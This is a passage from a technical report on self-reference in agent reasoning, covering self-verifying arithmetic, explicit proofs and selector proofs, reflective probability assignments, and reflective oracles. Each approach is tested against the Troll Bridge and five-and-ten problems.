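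Small changes to the rules can undo this. If the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", were an axiom for every φ, a tableau could split into cases on any φ, which would restore the missing rule. Willard examines the law's role in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020). For ordinary proofs with modus ponens, results by Pudlák and Robert Solovay show that even theories that prove only that every number has a successor cannot prove their own consistency.

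### A self-verifying agent at the bridge

Willard's theories remove the Löbian step of Troll Bridge, at least for the proof-based agent. (This is this report's own reasoning, since none of these papers is about the bridge.) Let W be one of the theories, let □ mean that a tableau proof exists in W, and suppose the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and W is inconsistent. Then:

1. W proves ¬□⊥, by its axiom about itself.
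2. W proves C → U = 10, from line 1 and the troll's rule.
3. The agent crosses, because this is the first proof it looks for.
4. W is consistent, so the bridge holds and the agent gets 10.

W doesn't prove X, because X is false and all of W's axioms are true. Löb's theorem has to fail for W, because otherwise W's proof of □⊥ → ⊥ would lead to a proof of ⊥.

This is the only response so far in which a proof-based agent crosses because it has *proved* that the bridge is safe. The agent obeys every proof it finds and needs no special counterfactuals. But the result depends on the troll and the agent using the same definition of proof. If the troll looks for an ordinary proof of a contradiction instead of a tableau, it will find one in the same cases, but W can't prove that the cases are the same, so the agent no longer has line 2.

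If Löb's theorem fails, the argument that an agent that weighs probabilities must refuse to cross fails too. The agent might still refuse, because its probabilities could make it pessimistic about crossing for some other reason.

The agent's arithmetic is also weaker. It can multiply any two numbers it is given but can't prove that its multiplication program always finishes, and an agent that plans ahead often needs such guarantees. It is also unclear whether the agent could trust a successor that uses W. Fallenstein's agents could trust a consistent successor to avoid disasters, but the argument for this combines the successor's proof with the proof of a counterexample, and it may not be possible to verify that step in W.

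### Trusting a given proof

Sergei Artemov's approach leaves PA as it is and distinguishes between two kinds of trust. If t is the code of a particular proof, write t:φ for "t is a proof of φ". PA can't generally prove □φ → φ, where □φ means that *some* proof exists. But it does prove t:φ → φ for every particular t and φ. Nogina (2014), in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*, gives a short argument:

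- If t is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, so it also proves t:φ → φ.
- If t is not a proof of φ, then PA can verify this by checking t. So it proves ¬(t:φ), and therefore t:φ → φ.

Logicians call this *explicit reflection*. An agent shown a thousand-page proof can check it and accept the conclusion, but it can't accept a conclusion merely because a proof exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* describes ordinary modal operators as implicit and terms like t as their explicit counterparts. Nogina's logic GLA contains both explicit reflection and Löb's principle, and everything it proves is true of PA, so the two principles are compatible.

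The distinction also resolves one version of the knower paradox. Take a sentence δ that is equivalent to "t is not a proof of δ". If t were a proof of δ, then δ would be true, and t would not be a proof of it. So t is not a proof of δ, which makes δ true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves δ, but it does so through a different proof, u, which is consistent with t not being a proof of δ. The paradox arises only when K doesn't record which proof the agent had. Dean (2014), in *Montague's Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic*, gives a related diagnosis. He splits Necessitation into separate principles about proofs and argues that one of them, about how particular proofs interact with the claim that a proof exists, is invalid.

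The agent needs the proof itself, or at least a way to check it. Nogina considers weaker evidence, □(u:φ), which means that PA proves that u is a proof of φ. Inferring φ from this for arbitrary u and φ is equivalent to assuming that PA is consistent. *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (2014) shows why consistency is needed. If φ is ⊥, then PA can refute u:⊥, so □(u:⊥) is equivalent to □⊥, and the inference becomes □⊥ → ⊥. Adding more boxes in front of u:φ gives increasingly strong assumptions, all weaker than trusting every existing proof.

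### Consistency one proof at a time

Artemov uses explicit proofs to challenge the usual reading of Gödel's second theorem. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, treats consistency as an infinite series of claims, "derivation 0 does not end in a contradiction", "derivation 1 does not end in a contradiction" and so on. A *selector proof* of such a series consists of a program s that produces a PA proof of each claim, and a single PA proof that the program always works:

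PA ⊢ for all x, s(x) : "x is not a proof of ⊥".

Given a derivation D, the program finds a number n such that D uses only the first n axioms of PA. For each n, PA can prove that these axioms are consistent by defining truth for sentences of limited complexity and showing that every line of a derivation from the axioms is true in this sense. The program writes out this proof for the n it found and extends it to show that D doesn't end in a contradiction. PA can prove that this method works for every D.

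This doesn't prove ¬□⊥. PA proves that each claim in the series has a proof, but concluding that they are all true requires inferring truth from the existence of unspecified proofs. PA could do this if a single finite set of its axioms were enough for all the proofs, because it can prove that a claim holds if it follows from such a set. But derivations with more complex sentences require more axioms, so no finite set is enough.

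Artemov (2026) argues in *Provability of Consistency* that the series is what mathematicians originally meant by consistency. A model of PA in which ¬□⊥ is false contains a "proof" of a contradiction whose code is a nonstandard number, which doesn't correspond to any derivation that someone could write down. Artemov concludes that the unprovability of ¬□⊥ doesn't prevent PA from verifying its own consistency, and that this removes a supposed barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI.

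The main difficulty is that a selector can succeed for a trivial reason, as an example from Artemov shows. Given x, the selector checks whether x is a proof of a contradiction. If x isn't, PA can confirm this by calculation. If x is, the selector uses the contradiction to prove that x isn't, since a contradiction implies everything. PA can verify that this selector always works, but the same method would work for an inconsistent theory, so its success is no evidence of consistency. Artemov replies that a selector has to come from a genuine mathematical argument, and that the usual approach also depends on an informal judgment about which formula expresses consistency. The comparison is fair, but an automated agent would need a way to make such judgments.

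PA can't give a selector proof of the consistency of the stronger theory PA + ¬□⊥. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found this result independently, and Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) reports it.

### What explicit proofs change at the bridge

The Löbian step of Troll Bridge still works. Artemov doesn't discuss the problem, so this is also the report's own reasoning. Explicit reflection and selector proofs add no theorems to PA, and Löb's theorem still holds for □. The agent looks for any proof about crossing, and the troll responds if any proof of a contradiction exists, so both use □. PA therefore still proves X. The selector gives a separate proof for each derivation that it won't set off the troll, but the agent needs a single proof that no derivation will.

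A designer could change the agent's decision rule so that it crosses when it has a selector proof of its logic's consistency. This agent would find Artemov's proof and cross. As with the agent whose counterfactual values were fixed in its program, PA would prove that it crosses but wouldn't prove X, and the bridge would hold. But the agent would be relying on its logic's consistency, which it hasn't proved. Without a way to reject trivial selectors, it would also cross if its logic were inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge.

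Explicit proofs help more with successors. The builder in the Löbian obstacle had to trust in advance whatever its successor might prove. If the successor has to present a proof t before each action, the builder can check t and rely on explicit reflection, without predicting what the successor will do. This is a form of supervision and works only while the builder is there to check. A builder that wants to hand over control still has to trust proofs that nobody has written yet.

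## Probabilities and oracles that describe themselves

An agent that reasons with probabilities may also need to assign them to statements about its own probabilities. The main theorem about updateless agents that approve of their successors, for example, assumes such beliefs without constructing them. Full self-knowledge leads to contradictions for such an agent, as it does for Smullyan's reasoners. The agent can avoid them by knowing its own probabilities only approximately, though the approximation can be arbitrarily close. It can still be certain of every theorem, so avoiding the contradictions doesn't require giving up logical omniscience.

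### A sentence about its own probability

Write P(φ) for the probability that the agent gives to φ, and suppose that its language has a symbol for this function. The fixed-point lemma then supplies a sentence G such that

G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2.

G is true if and only if the agent gives G a probability below one half. Suppose the agent knows its own probabilities exactly, so it is certain of every true statement that compares one of them with a fraction.

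- If P(G) < 1/2, the agent is certain of this. It is therefore certain of G, so P(G) = 1.
- If P(G) ≥ 1/2, the agent is certain of this too. It is therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0.

Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) has no consistent value.

Exact knowledge of certainty alone is already too much. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the principle that an agent certain of φ is also certain that it is certain of φ. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "P(λ) is not 1". A theory with this principle and some minimal axioms for probability proves each of these lines:

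1. If P(λ) = 1, the agent is certain that P(λ) = 1, by the principle.
2. If P(λ) = 1, the agent is certain of ¬λ, from line 1 and the definition of λ.
3. P(λ) is not 1, because the agent can't be certain of both λ and ¬λ.
4. λ, from line 3.
5. P(λ) = 1, because the agent is certain of whatever the theory proves.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. This argument is close to the one about Smullyan's reasoner, with certainty in place of belief. The probability axioms supply the assumption of consistency.

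### Knowing one's probabilities almost exactly

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a weaker principle that is consistent. For all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Assigning G a probability below or above 1/2 still leads to a contradiction, but assigning it exactly 1/2 no longer does. The principle makes the agent certain that P(G) lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and likewise for every narrower interval around 1/2. It does not determine which side of 1/2 the value lies on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to both G and "P(G) is below 1/2", which is consistent because the two statements are equivalent.

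*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, uses the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The agent assigns it a probability of 30%. When asked about the probability it assigned, the agent answers that there is a 30% chance it is slightly below 30% and a 70% chance it is slightly above.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Such a formula would produce a liar sentence. The agent's probabilities avoid this conflict because they don't have to match the truth. The agent assigns probability 1 to every theorem, but it can assign a probability between 0 and 1 to a true sentence that has no proof.

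*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) examines a framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir that lacks this freedom and gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1. No arithmetical formula can define such probabilities for the whole language, since it would also define arithmetical truth. The framework therefore requires a definition only for the simplest empirical sentences. The paper argues that this is unsatisfying, because the reason for using a richer language was to have beliefs about more complex sentences.

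### Why such an assignment exists

An assignment of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the probability axioms and gives 1 to every theorem. For any coherent P, F(P) is the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" whenever a < P(φ) < b. If P belongs to F(P), it describes itself correctly and satisfies the principle.

Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if F meets three conditions:

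- F(P) is never empty. The axioms don't mention the symbol P, so they can all be true when the symbol stands for the assignment P itself.
- F(P) contains all averages of its members. If two assignments are both certain of a sentence, so is their average.
- F(P) contains the right limits. Suppose that P₁, P₂, ... approach P, and that members of F(P₁), F(P₂), ... approach Q. Then Q must belong to F(P). This holds because, if a < P(φ) < b, the values Pₙ(φ) eventually lie between a and b as well. From then on the members are certain of this, and so is Q.

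Only the last condition fails for exact self-knowledge. Suppose Pₙ(φ) = 1/2 + 1/n, which converges to P(φ) = 1/2. Every exact description of Pₙ assigns probability 1 to the claim that φ's probability is above 1/2, and so does the limit of these descriptions. The limit therefore describes P wrongly. The weaker principle allows this limit because it requires certainty only about intervals with 1/2 strictly inside them.

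The first draft stated the theorem only for sentences without the symbol P. A reader pointed out that this made the theorem trivial, because an assignment using only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it. The proof already covered the full language, where G rules out such assignments.

Kakutani's theorem shows that an assignment exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. Another reader noted that the axioms can't mention P, so the induction scheme of PA, for example, doesn't apply to properties that involve the agent's probabilities. Yudkowsky also warned that nobody had yet worked out how an agent could use the result to trust its successors.

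### What the agent gets wrong about itself

The sentence λ, which is true if and only if P(λ) is below 1, can now be given a consistent probability. If P(λ) were below 1, the agent would be certain of this and hence of λ, so P(λ) would be 1, a contradiction. Therefore P(λ) = 1, which makes λ false, so the agent is certain of a false sentence. It believes that its probability for λ is less than 1 but greater than 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on without end.

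No ordinary number fits that description, so the agent's beliefs about itself hold only in structures with infinitely small quantities. The theories in the procrastination paradox had the same defect. Since λ is not a theorem, the agent still respects logic, but it is wrong about exact statements about its own mind.

The agent also doubts the principle it obeys. Let S be the sentence "0 < P(G) < 1/2". The agent gives S a probability of 1/2 and is certain that this probability is close to 1/2. According to the principle, if S is true, the agent's probability for S is 1. The agent therefore assigns a probability of 1/2 to the principle failing for S, although the principle never fails. Similarly, PA cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable. An agent that had to be certain of the principle before trusting a successor would reject an exact copy of itself.

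Self-description doesn't guarantee good choices either. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* constructed a variant of the five-and-ten problem with a sentence H that is true if and only if P(H) < 0.1. As before, P(H) must be 0.1. Action A yields 10 if H is false and 0 if H is true, so it seems to be worth 9, while action B yields 5. Yet there appears to be a self-describing assignment in which the agent is certain to take B and values A at less than 5.

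The agent's actual probability of taking A is 0, but it knows only that this probability is smaller than any positive fraction. Its description of itself therefore allows an infinitely small positive value, and dividing by that value can make H more than 50% likely given A. Another reader doubted that a stronger principle would help. If the agent's beliefs conditional on taking A also had to satisfy the principle, they would imply that A was not the best action, which contradicts the assumption that the agent takes it.

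At the troll's bridge, a self-describing assignment can even make the chicken rule fire. Let C again be "the agent crosses", and suppose the agent's theory can prove the facts about P that the Löbian derivation uses. The theory then proves that crossing gives −10, and that the agent crosses if and only if P(C) = 0. So the agent stays if and only if P(¬C) is below 1. This makes ¬C a sentence like λ, so P(¬C) = 1 and P(C) = 0.

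If the agent could read this exact value, the rule would make it cross while it was certain that it was staying, and the bridge would explode. The earlier guarantee that the rule never fires assumed that every sentence the theory doesn't refute has a positive probability, and a self-describing assignment can't satisfy that assumption. An agent that relied on its own description would instead see an infinitely small positive P(C), accept the value of −10, and stay.

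### An oracle that may answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies the same idea to programs instead of sentences. It starts with Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If each player is a program that predicts the other's move by running the other's code, neither ever finishes. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that use the oracle themselves.

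Let M be a program that can flip coins and consult an oracle O, and that outputs 0 or 1 with certainty of finishing. The query (M, p) asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules for every such query:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
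- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The oracle draws a fresh random answer for each call. Suppose a program asks the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If x < 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 1. Then x = 1, a contradiction.
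- If x > 1/2, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 0. Then x = 0, a contradiction.
- If x = 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

With a threshold of 0.3, the same reasoning gives x = 0.7, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The agent also assigns probability 0.3 to the 30% sentence.

The contrary program cannot reliably contradict the oracle because it receives only one random answer, not the probability of each answer. Suppose an ordinary program could calculate those probabilities to within 1/4. Another program could then use this calculation on a query about itself and output the bit that the oracle was less likely to return. This second program would flip no coins, so the oracle would have to return the program's output with probability 1, which contradicts that bit being the less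 likely answer. Therefore, no reflective oracle is computable.

Fallenstein and colleagues again use Kakutani's theorem to show that reflective oracles exist. They also give a constructive method for a finite set of queries whose programs ask only about each other. The method turns n queries, each making at most B calls, into a game with n(2B + 1) players, and any equilibrium gives the oracle's probabilities. Ten queries with at most three calls each produce a game with 70 players.

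### Several consistent answers

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. It needs a program W(a) that returns the outcome of action a, and a utility u between 0 and 1. It then asks the oracle whether the following program is more likely to output 1 than 0:

output 1 with probability (u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

The oracle's answer is the agent's action. In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the $10, with utility 1, and action 0 be taking the $5, with utility 0.5. The program outputs 1 with probability 0.75, so the agent takes the $10. It never searches for proofs, so it can't find a spurious one.

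When several such agents play a game, their choices always form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that makes the players follow it. This includes poor equilibria. Suppose that two agents each make one of the choices in the earlier problem with the green and red buttons, where a mixture pays nothing, and that both get the payoff. The game has three equilibria:

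| How the oracle makes both agents play | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|
| Always green | $10 |
| Always red | $5 |
| Green with probability 1/3 | $3.33 |

Each equilibrium is consistent with perfect prediction. If each agent's oracle predicts that the other will press red, both agents do best to press red, and the predictions come true. Nothing in the definition of the oracle selects the green equilibrium over the red one.

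A single program can produce the same ambiguity. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program outputs 1 more than half the time, then outputs the oracle's answer. The oracle can always answer 1, always answer 0, or give each answer half the time, and its rules don't determine which. Löb's theorem, by contrast, shows that Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, is provable. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* began as an attempt to analyse the corresponding sentences of the 2013 system, such as "This sentence is probably true", by proving a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

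### Approximating the oracle and predicting oneself

Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*. This means a program can produce a series of estimates that converge to the oracle's probabilities, but it can't compute how close the current estimate is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) corrects and extends that work, and also shows that not every reflective oracle is limit-computable.

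Players who learn about each other by Bayes' theorem learn well if each starts out giving some probability to the strategies the others actually use. This is hard to arrange, because the best reply to a large class of strategies is usually too complex to belong to the class. The class of strategies computable with one fixed reflective oracle avoids this difficulty, because it contains every computable strategy and also the best replies to beliefs about the class. In repeated games, players with suitable beliefs about this class eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium.

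The same construction allows an agent to predict itself. Marcus Hutter's *AIXI* is an idealised agent that considers all computable environments, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans for the highest reward. *Self-AIXI*, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, also predicts its own future actions. It plans only one step ahead and assumes that its later actions will match the prediction. Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers, and Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of policies for which this is true.

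Whether Self-AIXI learns to act as well as AIXI is still open. The existing argument requires Self-AIXI to behave reasonably after actions it doesn't take, and according to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that it does for any class of policies and environments. They also find it hard to justify the assumption that separate players share one oracle. Relying on one oracle is more natural for a single agent that uses it to model both itself and its surroundings.

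Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the oracle version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly because a program can approximate it. In their view, its serious limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would handle self-improvement, where the Löbian obstacle arises.

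### A predictor among its own hypotheses

Wyeth and Hutter also study a predictor without a reflective oracle that treats an agent's actions and observations as one sequence. In the simplest environment, each reward just repeats the preceding action. Even so, some sequences of actions prevent the predictor from learning this. No computable process generates these sequences, but AIXI's own choices aren't computable either. (Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence.)

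*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows how a reflective oracle solves this kind of problem. Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction behind AIXI, combines hypotheses about a sequence of bits and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The combined predictor is normally harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. An ordinary oracle makes both more powerful, but the predictor remains harder to compute. With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to its own class of hypotheses.

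This means that a hypothesis can use the predictor's own forecasts. Suppose that every even bit repeats the bit before it, and that the odd bits follow no computable rule. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that applies the rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd ones. The predictor can do only a limited amount worse than any of its hypotheses. On the odd bits the two forecasts are the same, so the limit applies to the even bits alone:

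the sum of ln(1 / probability given to the correct even bit) ≤ k ln 2,

where k is the length in bits of the extra description, plus a constant. If k is 100, the right-hand side is about 69.3. Each time the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability of 0.9 or less, it uses up at least 0.105 of this, so it can do so at most 657 times. Self-reference here helps the predictor to learn part of a pattern while remaining ignorant about the rest.

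The oracle's treatment of programs that may never finish is more arbitrary. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must treat it as outputting 1 with some probability from 0.5 to 0.8, but the definition doesn't specify which. For a program that never outputs anything, the range is from 0 to 1.

### What a forecast leaves open at the bridge

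This freedom matters if the troll searches for a contradiction in PA. Suppose the world program starts this search when the agent crosses, and reports an explosion if it finds a contradiction. Since PA is consistent, the search never ends. One reflective oracle may then assign an explosion probability 1, and another may assign it probability 0. The agent's choice depends on which oracle it has, although both satisfy the conditions for a reflective oracle.

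If the troll examines only proofs up to a fixed length, its search ends without finding a contradiction, the oracle gives the right answer, and the agent crosses. But this agent works out the outcome of crossing by putting "cross" into the program W(a), which its designer supplied. Fallenstein and colleagues assume this program rather than deriving it from the agent's knowledge of itself. This is the same method as replacing the agent's action with a constant in the five-and-ten problem, so this agent also defects against an exact copy of itself.

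Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop this separation between the agent and the world. Their agents predict their own actions together with their observations, and use reflective oracles to make their forecasts of each other consistent. The agents treat their choices as evidence about similar agents, much as in evidential decision theory. Two copies cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma because each expects the other to make the same choice.

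Evidential reasoning also causes the failure at the troll's bridge. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, their agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. An agent that stays off a safe bridge because it expects an explosion can satisfy this condition. It correctly predicts that it won't cross, and because it never crosses, it never sees that its prediction of an explosion is wrong.
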